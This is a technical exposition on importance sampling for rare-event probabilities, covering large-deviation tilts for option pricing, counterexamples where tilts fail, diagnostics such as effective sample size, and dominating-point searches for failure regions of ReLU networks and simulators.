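The second moment is at least v_ε². By Varadhan's lemma applied to F, v_ε² grows or shrinks at a rate equal to twice the largest value of F(z) − |z|²/2. If the swap is valid, the second moment under the chosen shift has the same rate, so the shift is logarithmically efficient.

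The growth condition on F does not guarantee that the swap is valid. A sufficient further condition is that F is concave, so that its graph lies below each of its tangents. An argument in Setayeshgar and Wang (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Rainbow Option Pricing*, shows why this helps. When the maximum of F(z) − |z|²/2 is at a point μ where F is smooth, the slope of F there equals μ. Concavity then gives F(z) ≤ F(μ) + μ·(z − μ) for every z. Putting this into the recorded value, the payoff times the weight, gives

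exp(F(z) − μ·z + |μ|²/2) ≤ exp(F(μ) − |μ|²/2)

The right-hand side does not depend on z, so it is an upper bound on the value recorded for any draw. Its square bounds the second moment, just as the largest possible weight did for sums of independent terms.

Many payoffs do not have a concave logarithm. A simple example is a payoff that is large for both very high and very low prices. Setayeshgar and Wang note that conditions of this kind do not hold in general, for example when an option on several shares can pay out in more than one way.

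### The option example

For the call option, F(z) = ln(S − 150) is concave wherever the option pays. F(z) − z²/2 is largest where its slope is zero:

0.2 · S/(S − 150) = z

The solution is z = 2.54, where the share price is 162.83 and the option pays 12.83. This is higher than the 2.13 at which the option starts to pay, because an outcome exactly at the strike pays nothing. A higher z makes the payoff larger but the outcome less likely, and these two effects balance at 2.54.

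The recorded value is at most 12.83 · exp(−2.54²/2), or about 0.51, which is 2.7 times the true price. Reading the lemma's limit as an estimate of the price at ε = 1 gives the same figure. Like the exponential in Cramér's theorem, it is too crude to report as the price.

Since Z is a single normal number, we can calculate the variance for any shift:

| Mean of Z under the proposal, μ | Share of draws that pay | Draws for 10% relative error |
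|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1.7% | 11,500 |
| 1 | 13% | 860 |
| 2.13 (where the payoff starts) | 50% | 135 |
| 2.54 (large-deviation choice) | 66% | 100 |
| 2.69 (lowest variance) | 71% | 97 |
| 4 | 97% | 400 |

The large-deviation choice needs about 115 times fewer draws than naive sampling and only three more draws than the best shift. The theory guarantees this only in the limit of small ε.

With many random inputs, finding μ requires its own numerical method. At a smooth maximum, the gradient of F at μ equals μ, so one approach is to guess a μ, compute the gradient there, and use the result as the next guess. Glasserman and colleagues abandoned this iteration because it did not always converge. It also fails for our option. A starting guess of 2.50 leads to 2.78 and then to 1.62, where the option pays nothing and F is −∞. Their refined version approximates the payoff by a straight line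 at each step and solves the resulting equation exactly. From 2.50 it goes to 2.535 and then to 2.538, which is correct to three decimals.

Their 1998 paper also measured how much computation the search takes. One test priced an Asian option, which pays according to the average share price over a period, in a model where the share's volatility is random. Each path needed 64 random numbers. A full search for μ took 402 evaluations of the payoff and cut the variance by a factor of 30.6. A rough approximation, about 19% away from the optimum, took 65 evaluations and cut the variance by a factor of 28.8. With a higher strike price, the factors were 43.0 for the full search and 27.9 for the approximation.

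These factors include the effect of stratification, a second technique that spreads the draws evenly along a chosen direction. The 1999 paper explains that the shift removes the variability from the linear part of the log payoff, and stratification removes much of the variability from the quadratic part. Together they cut the variance about 1,300-fold for an Asian option with constant volatility and 16 dates, while using 10% more computing time per path. Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin's patent on the method, *Pricing of options using importance sampling and stratification/ Quasi-Monte Carlo*, reports a factor of up to 16,000 for certain Asian options.

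### Continuous time

Brownian motion, the continuous random path behind the Black–Scholes model, is the limit of a sum of many small independent normal steps. Let W(t) be its value at time t. If each step lasts Δ, the change in W over a step is √Δ times a standard normal number. Adding a drift of h′(t) per unit of time shifts that normal number by √Δ·h′(t). Multiplying the weights of all the steps and letting Δ go to zero gives

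weight = exp(−∫ h′(t) dW(t) + ½ ∫ h′(t)² dt)

where W is the simulated path, including its added drift. Girsanov's theorem establishes that this is the correct weight. It also covers drifts that depend on the path so far, as long as the weights average to 1 under the proposal. Pham gives a standard sufficient condition, Novikov's criterion, which limits how large the drift can get. A drift that we fix in advance meets it automatically if ∫ h′(t)² dt is finite.

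In 2008 Paolo Guasoni and Scott Robertson used this weight to extend the 1999 method to continuous time, in *Optimal importance sampling with explicit formulas in continuous time*. In their setting F depends on a whole path x(t), and the rate function for Brownian motion with small noise is ½ ∫ x′(t)² dt. The problem is then to find the path, starting at zero, that maximises

F(x) − ½ ∫ x′(t)² dt

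The drift to add at each moment is the slope of this path. Finding the maximising path is a problem in the calculus of variations, which has standard methods for solving it.

The payoff of our call option depends only on where the path ends. A straight line has the smallest ∫ x′(t)² dt of all paths to a given endpoint, so the best drift is constant. It adds 2.54 over the year, the same as before. For an option on the geometric average of the price over the year, an early rise lifts the average more than a late one because it affects more of the year's prices. The best path is then proportional to t − t²/2, and it makes three quarters of its rise in the first six months.

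Pham also describes drifts that depend on the current share price. One of them gives zero variance, but its formula contains the option's price at every future time and share price, so it is as circular as the ideal proposal Q*. Large-deviation theory can approximate those prices. For a contract that pays one unit if the share price reaches a barrier K before expiry, the resulting drift in the Black–Scholes model is ln(K/S)/(σ × time left), where S is the current share price and σ is the volatility. This drift pushes the simulated price toward the barrier and adjusts as the price changes.

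### Jumps, random volatility and a choice of limits

Share prices sometimes jump, and changing the drift does not make jumps more frequent. Genin and Tankov (2016), in *Optimal importance sampling for Lévy Processes*, treat models in which prices move by independent jumps. They use the Esscher transform, the exponential tilt from Cramér's proof, with a strength that can vary over the life of the option. To choose the tilt, they again use Varadhan's lemma to replace the variance with a proxy that is easier to minimise. The probability of large jumps must fall at least exponentially with their size, and the simplest form of the result requires the log of the payoff to be concave. In their tests, the chosen tilt gave a variance very close to that of the best tilt of this form.

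In the Heston model, which banks use widely, the volatility follows its own random path and can fall to zero. Robertson (2010), in *Sample Path Large Deviations and Optimal Importance Sampling for Stochastic Volatility Models*, points out that the standard large deviation results do not cover such models, so the first condition of Varadhan's lemma needs a new proof.

Geha, Jacquier and Žurič (2021), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Importance Sampling in the Heston Model*, compare several families in which to embed the Heston problem, including one that shrinks the noise and another that shortens the time to expiry. If they apply the short-time limit to the weight as well as to the price, the term ½ ∫ h′(t)² dt drops out, so nothing penalises an excessive drift and the optimisation has no solution. They also solve the swapped problem, in which the minimum is taken first, but do not prove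 that the swap is valid for their model.

Even when two limits both give a usable answer, the resulting proposals can differ a lot. Setayeshgar and Wang tested this on an option that pays the amount by which the difference between two share prices exceeds a strike. The shares start at 35 and 30, with volatilities of 30% and 40%. Its log payoff is concave, so the classical small-noise family leads to a constant drift, as in the 1999 method. Their alternative family shrinks the noise but leaves the payoff alone. It leads to a "universal" scheme that depends only on the distance to the nearest outcome that pays, and pushes each path further in the direction it has already taken. Each estimate used 100,000 draws:

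| Strike | Estimated price (constant drift) | Relative error (constant drift) | Variance reduction, constant drift | Variance reduction, universal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2038 | 0.24% | 18 times | 2.4 times |
| 40 | 0.0897 | 0.33% | 138 times | 9.6 times |
| 60 | 0.0060 | 0.39% | 1,699 times | 76 times |

The price falls two-hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the relative error of the constant drift rises by about 60%, as expected of a logarithmically efficient method. The universal scheme is also logarithmically efficient, in its own limit, but at the highest strike its variance is 22 times larger than the constant drift's. Its advantage is that it works for payoffs with no concavity.

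### Yes-or-no payoffs

All of these methods rely on things a pricing model provides. They need the exact probability distribution of the noise to derive the rate function. They need a formula for the weight of each draw, which is simple for a shifted normal distribution and follows from Girsanov's theorem in continuous time. They also need a payoff whose logarithm a computer can maximise, preferably using its gradient.

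A failure rate is the price of an option that pays 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm of this payoff jumps from 0 inside the failure region to −∞ outside it, so it isn't continuous, and Varadhan's lemma as stated above does not apply. (A call option's log payoff is also −∞ below the strike, but it falls gradually as the payoff shrinks to zero.) Setayeshgar and Wang use a version of the lemma that assumes normal noise and allows such a jump at the edge of an open or closed region.

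For a plain probability we can go back to the definition of a large deviation principle, which has separate bounds for the two kinds of set. If A is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, then

the upper limit of ε ln P(X_ε is in A) ≤ −(smallest value of I on A)

If A is open, meaning that it includes none of its boundary, then

the lower limit of ε ln P(X_ε is in A) ≥ −(smallest value of I on A)

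For a general failure region, we apply the first bound to the region including its whole boundary and the second to the region without its boundary. If the smallest value of I is the same in both cases, the bounds agree and the probability has a definite exponential rate. This holds for the event that our share ends above 150, where the smallest value is 2.13²/2. It fails if the region consists of a few isolated points, because removing the boundary leaves nothing and the lower bound is trivial. With normal noise, the true probability of hitting those points is zero.

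The rule for choosing μ still makes sense when the bounds meet. Since F is zero throughout the failure region, maximising F(z) − |z|²/2 means finding the point of the region nearest to the origin. This is the region's dominating point if the whole region lies on or beyond the plane through that point perpendicular to the line from the origin. For an option that pays 1 if the share ends above 150, the rule gives a shift of 2.13. A relative error of 10% then takes about 250 draws, compared with 5,900 for naive sampling.

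We could find that point easily because we had a formula for the share price. An optimiser given only the yes-or-no payoff has no slope to follow, since F is flat inside the region and −∞ outside it. Ordinary options have a milder form of this problem, because every outcome below the strike pays zero. The 1998 paper gets around it by searching with the average price minus the strike, keeping negative values instead of replacing them with zero. The optimiser then has a slope to follow even among outcomes that pay nothing, because this value changes with how far the average price is below the strike.

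## When does a tilt chosen by the theory give a wrong answer?

The proof that a tilt is logarithmically efficient works only if the whole failure region lies beyond a plane through its dominating point. If part of the region lies elsewhere, the same tilt can do worse than naive Monte Carlo. According to *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities*, John Sadowsky and James Bucklew had shown that an efficient tilt for estimating the probability that an average exceeds a threshold exists whenever the Gärtner–Ellis theorem applies. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, then studied events that can happen in more than one way. They found tilts chosen by the usual large-deviation rule whose variance shrinks more slowly than that of naive sampling, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite.

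### A failure region in two parts

Suppose that a standard normal variable Z counts as a failure if it is above 3 or below −3.2. The right-hand part has probability 0.00135 and the left-hand part 0.00069, so p = 0.00204. Among failures, the density is highest at 3, so the large-deviation rule is to sample from a normal distribution centred at 3. Each failing draw gets the weight exp(−3Z + 4.5).

This proposal works very well for the right-hand part. But a draw below −3.2 would have to fall more than 6.2 standard deviations below the new mean, which has probability 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of even one such draw in a run of 10,000 is about one in 350,000. Almost every run therefore estimates only the probability of the right-hand part, about 0.00135. The relative error calculated from the draws is 1.8%, so the tester would quote a 95% interval of roughly 0.00130 to 0.00140. The estimate misses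 a third of the risk, and the true value is 28 standard errors above it.

The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare runs that contain a left-hand failure overestimate the probability by enough to offset the underestimates in the other runs. The weight of such a failure is at least exp(14.1), or 1.3 million. One of them in a run of 10,000 draws would raise the estimated probability to at least 133, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

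As for a one-sided event, completing the square gives the exact second moment:

second moment = e⁹ · P(a normal variable with mean −3 and standard deviation 1 lands in the failure region)

The left-hand part begins only 0.2 below −3, so this probability is 0.42 and the second moment is about 3,400. The second moment for naive sampling is p, or 0.00204, about 1.7 million times smaller. Reaching a 10% relative error takes 49,000 draws with naive sampling and 82 billion with the tilt.

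### How far away the second part has to be

The formula shows that when the tilt aims at μ, failures near its mirror image, −μ, increase the second moment and therefore the variance. For normal noise, the general condition given in *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) is that μ must be the point in the failure region nearest to −μ. In the example, μ = 3 is six units from −3, so the condition holds only if the left-hand part of the failure region begins at −9 or below.

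| Left-hand failures begin at | Share of all failures | Tilted draws for 10% relative error | Naive draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 0.34 | 82 billion | 49,000 |
| −5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 billion | 74,000 |
| −7 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 million | 74,000 |
| −9 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 780 | 74,000 |
| nowhere | 0 | 340 | 74,000 |

If the left-hand part begins at −7, it contains fewer than one failure in a billion, yet it multiplies the number of draws needed by about 40,000. But an estimate with a large variance can still be accurate in a typical run. If the left-hand part begins at −5, a typical run gives 0.00135, which is within a fraction of a percent of the truth because so little of the risk is missing. The variance is huge only because of runs so rare that nobody will ever see one. If the left-hand part begins at −3.2, a typical run is badly wrong too.

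Averages of n normal terms reproduce two of Glasserman and Wang's findings. Suppose failure means an average above a or below −b, with b larger than a, and that we tilt each term to have mean a. The left-hand failures then contribute a second moment that changes like

exp(n[a² − (b − a)²/2])

If b is less than about 2.41a, the bracket is positive and the second moment grows without limit as the event gets rarer. If b is between 2.41a and 2.73a, the second moment shrinks, but more slowly than that of naive sampling. Between 2.73a and 3a, the tilt beats naive sampling but isn't logarithmically efficient, and from 3a onwards it is. Cramér's theorem gives the correct rate for p in all these cases, because the right-hand part is exponentially more likely than the left-hand part. The left-hand part therefore drops out of the limit that identifies the most likely failure, but its weights can be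 large enough for it to dominate the second moment.

Shifting the mean of a normal distribution can't produce an infinite variance, but tilting other distributions can. For example, if a variable's density falls like exp(−2x) to the right of zero and like exp(−|x|) to the left, a tilt of θ = 1.5 moves its mean to 1.6. Outcomes on the left have weights proportional to exp(1.5|x|), which grow faster than the original density falls. If every outcome below some negative threshold is a failure, the average weight over those failures under the original density is infinite, and so is the estimator's variance, however far out the threshold is.

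A tilt can also give a wrong answer when the failure region is connected. For example, if a system with two normal inputs fails everywhere outside a circle around the origin, every point on the circle is equally likely, so a tilt towards any one of them rarely samples the opposite side. Li and colleagues warn that the condition is hard to verify when there are many inputs.

### One tilt for each dominating point

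The tester can fix this by aiming at both parts. Before each draw, the tester tosses a coin to choose between a normal distribution centred at 3 and one centred at −3.2. The draw's weight is the original density divided by the average of the two proposal densities. Dividing by the average keeps every weight to at most twice what the better-placed tilt would have given. If the tester divided only by the density that produced the draw, a finite sample could again contain enormous weights, for instance when a draw from the distribution centred at 3 lands on the left.

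This mixture needs only about 390 draws for a 10% relative error. Choosing the right-hand tilt two-thirds of the time, in line with the two probabilities, reduces that to about 350.

Sadowsky and Bucklew described such mixtures in 1990, with one tilt per dominating point and the points chosen so that their half-spaces together cover the failure region. Glasserman and Wang's own fixes also give explicit weight to the less likely ways of failing, which the leading term of the asymptotics ignores. Starting from the counterexamples, Chan and Lai proved in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) that certain mixtures of tilts are asymptotically optimal.

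To use a mixture of tilts, the tester has to find all the dominating points that matter, because a mixture that leaves out one nearby part of the region has the same defect as the single tilt. With m tilts in equal shares, the weights can be up to m times larger than if each tilt had handled its own part alone. That increase is modest for two tilts but serious for ten thousand. For failures outside a circle, no finite set of points is enough, because the half-planes always leave gaps just outside the circle. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the points can take more computation than the sampling, and for a neural network it is a hard search problem in itself.

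### Tilts that depend on the current state

When the random input arrives in steps, the tilt can depend on the steps so far. The two-sided example can be rewritten as a sum of 25 standard normal terms that fails if the total is at least 15 or at most −16, since dividing the sum by 5 gives Z. The fixed tilt adds 0.6 to the mean of every term. Suppose the sum is −4 after ten terms. The remaining fifteen terms would have to average 1.27 for the sum to reach 15, but only −0.8 for it to reach −16. The fixed tilt still pushes the sum upwards, so a sample that ends below −16 gets an enormous weight. A state-dependent tilt would switch to −0.8 and push the sum towards the failure that is now closer.

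The weight is still easy to calculate because it is the product of each step's ratio of original to tilted density. The estimate stays unbiased as long as each step's tilt depends only on earlier steps.

Paul Dupuis and Hui Wang showed in 2004 that schemes of this kind, in which the tilt depends on the running average, can be asymptotically optimal for sums of independent terms. They argued that large-deviation theory supports an adaptive tilt and that the fixed tilt came from misinterpreting it. Setayeshgar and Wang's universal scheme for pricing options is also of this kind.

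A tilt that changes with the current state can take more computation to choose than a fixed one. For sums in one dimension it takes a line of arithmetic, but in general the tester has to find the most likely route to failure from every state that a path might visit. Li and colleagues note that one asymptotically optimal sampler for randomly forced differential equations has to repeat this search many times along each simulated path, whereas a fixed tilt needs it only once.

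### Keeping a share of the original distribution

A defensive mixture draws a fixed share α of its cases from the original distribution P and the rest from the tilt. The proposal probability of any case is then at least α times its original probability, so

weight = P(x)/Q(x) ≤ 1/α

If a tenth of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10. More generally, if a fraction α of the draws come from P, the second moment is at most p/α, so a defensive mixture never needs much more than 1/α times as many draws as naive Monte Carlo. The mixture also makes the variance finite in the example with unequal exponential tails. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace mixture proposals of this general kind to Tim Hesterberg. They credit Art Owen and Yi Zhou with a practical version that adds control variates, quantities with known averages that help cancel sampling error.

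In the two-sided example, a mixture of 90% tilted and 10% original distribution needs about 166,000 draws. This is far fewer than the 82 billion needed with the tilted distribution alone, but naive sampling would need less than a third as many draws as the mixture.

| Proposal | Chance that a draw is a left-hand failure | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.07% | 49,000 |
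| Tilt to 3 | 0.00000003% | 82 billion |
| Half tilt to 3, half tilt to −3.2 | 25% | 390 |
| 90% tilt to 3, 10% original | 0.007% | 166,000 |

Even with bounded weights, a run of ordinary length can give a wrong estimate. Of 10,000 draws from the defensive mixture, about 1,000 come from the original distribution, and these contain on average 0.7 left-hand failures. About half of such runs contain none, and they give the same estimate of about 0.00135, with the same small error bar, as the unprotected tilt. The mixture is therefore no better at finding an unsuspected kind of failure than naive sampling with a tenth of the budget.

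### Variables with heavy tails

Some distributions can't be exponentially tilted towards large values because the normalizing constant of the tilted density, E[exp(θX)], is infinite. For example, if the density falls like a power of x, such as x⁻⁴, its product with exp(θx) eventually grows with x for any positive θ.

The lognormal distribution has the same problem, even though all its moments are finite. Share prices are lognormal in the Black–Scholes model, so they have no exponential tilt. Option-pricing simulations avoid this by tilting the normal variable Z from which they calculate the price. But this approach doesn't by itself produce a good proposal for a sum of many heavy-tailed terms.

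The tilt can also fail for such sums because a large total usually comes from one very large term, while the others stay near their typical sizes. Suppose each of 25 independent terms exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1. The chance that some term exceeds 1,000 is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that two terms both exceed 500 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, more than a million times smaller. If the terms were normally distributed, a large total would usually come from all 25 being slightly larger. Here, any of the 25 terms could be the very large one, so the event can happen in 25 different ways, and a proposal that makes every term moderately larger resembles none of them.

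A tester could cut off the distribution at a maximum value and tilt the rest, but the proposal then misses every failure caused by a larger jump. Better methods build the jump into the proposal, for example by giving each step a probability of drawing from the far tail that depends on how far the sum still has to go. Chatterjee and Diaconis single out a family of methods by Jose Blanchet and co-authors as particularly successful for heavy tails. Blanchet and his co-authors use Lyapunov functions, which here are upper bounds on the second moment from each state that they guess and then check step by step.

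### How many draws are enough?

The variance gave an alarming answer for left-hand failures beginning at −5, where typical runs were accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proposed a different measure. Let Q* be the ideal proposal, the original distribution conditioned on failure, and let Q be the proposal that the tester actually uses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q* to Q is

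L = the average of ln[Q*(x)/Q(x)] over cases x drawn from Q*

It is zero if Q equals Q* and grows as Q gives typical failures less probability than they should have. Their theorem puts the required number of draws at around exp(L). With exp(L + t) draws, where t is positive, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(ln[Q*(x)/Q(x)] > L + t/2)

where the probability is over failures x drawn from Q*. With only exp(L − t) draws, a companion bound limits the chance that the estimate comes anywhere near p. As Li and colleagues note, it will usually be far too low.

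Naive Monte Carlo is a simple case. Its proposal is the original distribution P, and every failing case satisfies Q*(x) = P(x)/p. The ratio Q*(x)/Q(x) is then 1/p for every failure, so L = ln(1/p) and

exp(L) = 1/p

The threshold is the number of draws in which a tester expects one failure. It is sharp because there is no spread around the average, which makes the probability under the square root zero. A hundred times as many draws gives a 10% error.

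exp(L) is only about 3.5 for the tilt to 3 when left-hand failures begin at −5. The logarithm keeps a few extremely unlikely weights from dominating, just as they don't dominate in typical runs.

With left-hand failures at −3.2, exp(L) is about 2,170 for the tilt, compared with 491 for naive sampling. This correctly ranks the tilt as worse than naive sampling, but 2,170 draws are far too few. Two-thirds of failures are on the right, where Q*/Q is at most 5.5, and the other third are on the left, where it is at least 650 million. L averages the logarithms of these ratios, so exp(L) falls between the two groups and describes neither. This is consistent with the theorem, since the probability under its square root stays at about a third and the error bound exceeds 1.

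Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap with a necessary and sufficient condition. In a sequence of problems where the event may become rarer and the number of draws n may grow, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 exactly when [Q*(x)/Q(x)]/n converges to zero for failures drawn from Q*. In practice, n has to be much larger than Q*/Q for nearly all failures, weighted by how often they really occur. The tester can ignore the 0.02% of failures beyond −5 but not a third of all failures, so the tilt to 3 needs several billion draws before it typically gives the right answer.

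Beh and colleagues also show that the estimate's variance and the KL divergence can disagree completely when the failure region has only one part. For failures above 3, the normal distribution with the smallest KL divergence from Q* has mean 3.28 and variance 0.07. Its exp(L) is about 1.4, better than the plain tilt's 3.5. But its right-hand tail falls much faster than the original distribution's, so failures far above 3 get huge weights and the estimate's variance is infinite, as it is whenever the proposal's variance is less than half the original's. Adaptive methods that fit a normal proposal by minimising the KL divergence, known as cross-entropy methods, target this distribution. When Li and colleagues ran one repeatedly, most runs had a small calculated error and a few had a very large one. Beh and colleagues conjecture that naive sampling may converge faster than this fitted proposal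 once the sample is large enough for naive sampling to work.

### What the draws can't reveal

To calculate L, the tester would have to know how failures are distributed, which is what the sampling was meant to find out. In practice testers look at the draws, and a common summary is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it back to a ratio of two variances: the number of draws from the target distribution that would give as precise an estimate as the N weighted draws. Nobody can usually compute that ratio, so practice replaces it with

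effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This approximation equals N if all weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Elvira and colleagues point out that it can never fall below 1, although the true value is zero when the variance is infinite. They also note that it ignores the quantity being estimated and where the draws lie.

Li and colleagues apply the effective sample size formula to the recorded values, counting non-failures as zero. In the two-sided example, a typical run of 10,000 draws from the tilt to 3 then has an effective sample size of about 2,300. For 10,000 naive draws, the effective sample size equals the number of failures, about 20. The naive estimate of 0.0020 is imprecise, with a relative error of 22%, but it is right. A tester who chose the run with the larger effective sample size would pick the tilted run's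 wrong estimate.

Applying the formula to all 10,000 weights, including those of non-failures, doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on which values count as failures. In very long runs, the effective sample size is about one for every 8,100 draws, even when only values above 3 count as failures and the tilt is excellent.

A better formula can't solve this problem. The draws, weights and recorded failures are identical for the two-sided event and the event that Z is above 3, unless the run contains a draw below −3.2, which happens once in 350,000 runs. Any diagnostic computed from them therefore gives the same result for both events, even though the estimate is accurate for the one-sided event and misses a third of the risk for the two-sided one. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes several alternatives, such as the entropy of the weights or the inverse of the largest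 weight, but these also use only the weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) concludes that a low effective sample size indicates a problem, but a high one doesn't rule one out.

The observed variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below that tolerance. Some problems need more draws than that, so a small estimated variance isn't a reliable sign of convergence. Their bound on the sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. They suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the total weight, with 1% as a possible limit. This catches cases where the weights are spread over many orders of magnitude, but they also give a counterexample in which half the probability is on one point that the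 sampler hardly ever draws. The tilt to 3 also passes their check, with the largest weight making up less than 0.1% of the total.

A second proposal can reveal that an estimate is incomplete. A tilt to −3.2 would typically give 0.0007 rather than 0.00135, so at least one of the two estimates must be missing something. Yang and colleagues took another precaution with language models, where weights multiply over long sequences of tokens. They tested their method on events whose probabilities they could estimate independently. They used effective sample size during training to adjust how strongly to penalise the proposal for departing from the original model, but they judged the accuracy of their results against the independent estimates.

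Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studied the same problem in neural networks trained to sample from a given density. One sampler that reproduced a single component of an eight-part distribution had an effective sample size of 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Xu's remedy is a separate search that climbs the density from many starting points and compares the peaks it finds with those the sampler visits. On test distributions with known answers, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. The search requires first and second derivatives of the density. With R starting points, it can miss a peak that fewer than about one in R starting points lead to, however much probability the peak holds. Xu also proved that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing region, because a narrow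 peak far from every evaluated point could hold nearly all of the probability while barely changing the measured values.

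## Do the guarantees carry over to neural networks with continuous inputs?

The most favourable case for the theory is a small neural network with normally distributed inputs. Because the network is an explicit formula, a tester can use an optimisation program to analyse all of its inputs at once, rather than only evaluating individual points. The tester also knows the exact weight of every draw, since the inputs are normally distributed.

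### The nearest failing input

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, and we add independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance ε to each pixel value. The classifier fails if it gives the noisy image a different label. Let d be the Euclidean distance from the photograph to the nearest failing image. This is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation (a small change that causes a wrong label).

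The noise is √ε times a vector of standard normal numbers. Its rate function is therefore half the squared length of the perturbation, and the smallest value of this over the failure region is d²/2. The large deviation principle gives

−ε ln p → d²/2 as ε → 0

so p shrinks like exp(−d²/(2ε)). The nearest failing image is the most likely one, and the large-deviation tilt shifts the mean of the noise to it. To find the tilt, the tester has to solve the same problem as an attacker who wants to fool the classifier with the smallest possible change.

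In this limit the network stays fixed and the noise gets weaker. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, proved that the same exponent holds in another limit, where the noise stays fixed and the threshold that the model's output has to exceed gets higher. In the published version, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that their limit is more natural for risk assessment, since a tester might ask about crashes above higher and higher speeds. But a classifier makes a mistake as soon as a wrong label outscores the right one, so the threshold on the score difference is fixed at zero. A deployed classifier has one noise level and one threshold, and neither limit determines how close p is to exp(−d²/(2ε)) at those values.

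### Finding every dominating point

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. The failure region is therefore a union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. A network with 40 units has up to 2⁴⁰ on-off patterns, about a trillion, so checking them one at a time isn't practical.

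Bai and colleagues use mixed-integer programming instead, which minimises a function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. They give each unit a variable z that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If x is the unit's input, y is its output, and x always lies between l and u, four inequalities reproduce the unit exactly:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz

The inequalities force y to equal x when z = 1 and to equal zero when z = 0. The solver minimises the squared distance from the original input, subject to these inequalities and to the requirement that the network fails. It can discard a group of on-off patterns once it has proved that none of them contains a failure closer than the nearest one found so far.

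The first solution, a₁, is the nearest failing input. A tilt to a₁ handles every failure on or beyond the plane that passes through a₁ and is perpendicular to the line from the original input to a₁. The tester excludes that half-space with an extra constraint, called a cutting plane, and runs the solver again to get a₂. The search ends when the solver proves that no failing inputs remain. For the earlier event in which a normal variable is above 3 or below −3.2, the first search would return 3, the second −3.2, and the third nothing. The proposal is then an equally weighted mixture of tilts, one to each dominating point.

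Bai and colleagues proved that this mixture is logarithmically efficient as the threshold rises, for any piecewise-linear model with normal inputs that can still fail at every threshold. One step of their proof is more useful to a tester with a single model, because it needs no limit. Suppose the search finds r dominating points. Each tilt makes up 1/r of the proposal, and none of the points is closer than d, so no failing draw can have a weight above

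M = r · exp(−d²/(2ε))

A quantity between 0 and M with mean p has the largest variance when it takes only the values 0 and M. The tilted estimate's relative error is therefore at most that of a plain count, with the same number of draws, of an event with probability p/M. For a classifier with a single flat boundary at d = 5 and noise with variance 1, p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and p/M is 0.077. The bound guarantees a 10% relative error within about 1,200 draws, and the tilted estimate needs 570 draws to reach it.

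Unlike the effective sample size, M comes from the solver rather than the draws. If the solver has finished its search, M accounts for every region, including any that the draws missed.

Bai and colleagues tested only small networks. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each, and its failure region had one dominating point. As they weakened the noise, the relative error of the tilted estimate rose about fourfold, compared with elevenfold for a uniform proposal. In another test, the failure region had two separate parts, and the search found a point in each.

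Their most realistic test used gamma-ray telescope data with ten features per image. They trained a network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons to tell gamma rays from background radiation, and it reached 87% accuracy. They then added noise to one correctly classified case and estimated how often the label changed. The search found 217 dominating points for this network and 53 for a random forest trained on the same data. With 50,000 draws, the 95% confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level.

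A tester may not need all 217 points. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overconservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that judging a proposal by its variance is too strict, as the earlier example with failures below −5 illustrates. But a tester who hasn't found the other points can't be sure they are all far enough away to ignore.

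### Learning the failure region of a black box

Testers can often run a system, such as a driving simulator, without having a formula for it. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) train a ReLU network to predict which inputs cause failures and then search that network for dominating points. The trained network may label some real failures as safe, and the estimate would then leave them out.

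They prevent this by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which applies when all failures lie in the direction of larger inputs. Under this assumption, if an input fails, so does every input that is at least as large in every coordinate. So if an input is safe, the whole box between it and the origin is also safe. Their method collects safe and failing examples and forms the union of the boxes for the safe ones. It then trains the classifier and sets the threshold so that every input the classifier labels safe lies inside this union. The region labeled as failing therefore contains every true failure, possibly along with some safe inputs.

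The mixture of tilts estimates the probability of this larger region, which is an upper bound on p. A poor classifier makes the bound looser, but it remains valid. Arief and colleagues prove an "efficiency certificate" for this estimate, meaning that the number of draws needed to avoid a serious underestimate grows at most like a power of ln(1/p). Like logarithmic efficiency, this doesn't determine how many draws a particular system needs.

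We could skip the classifier and search for the dominating points of everything outside the boxes. But the boxes have a jagged boundary, and each inward corner can add a dominating point that has nothing to do with the real system. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), a longer version of the work, describes many of these points as unnecessary. Arief and colleagues compared the two approaches on a problem with two inputs and on a simulated car-following problem:

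| Test | Dominating points, boxes alone | Dominating points, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 64 | 2 |
| Car following, 15 inputs | 5,644 | 42 |

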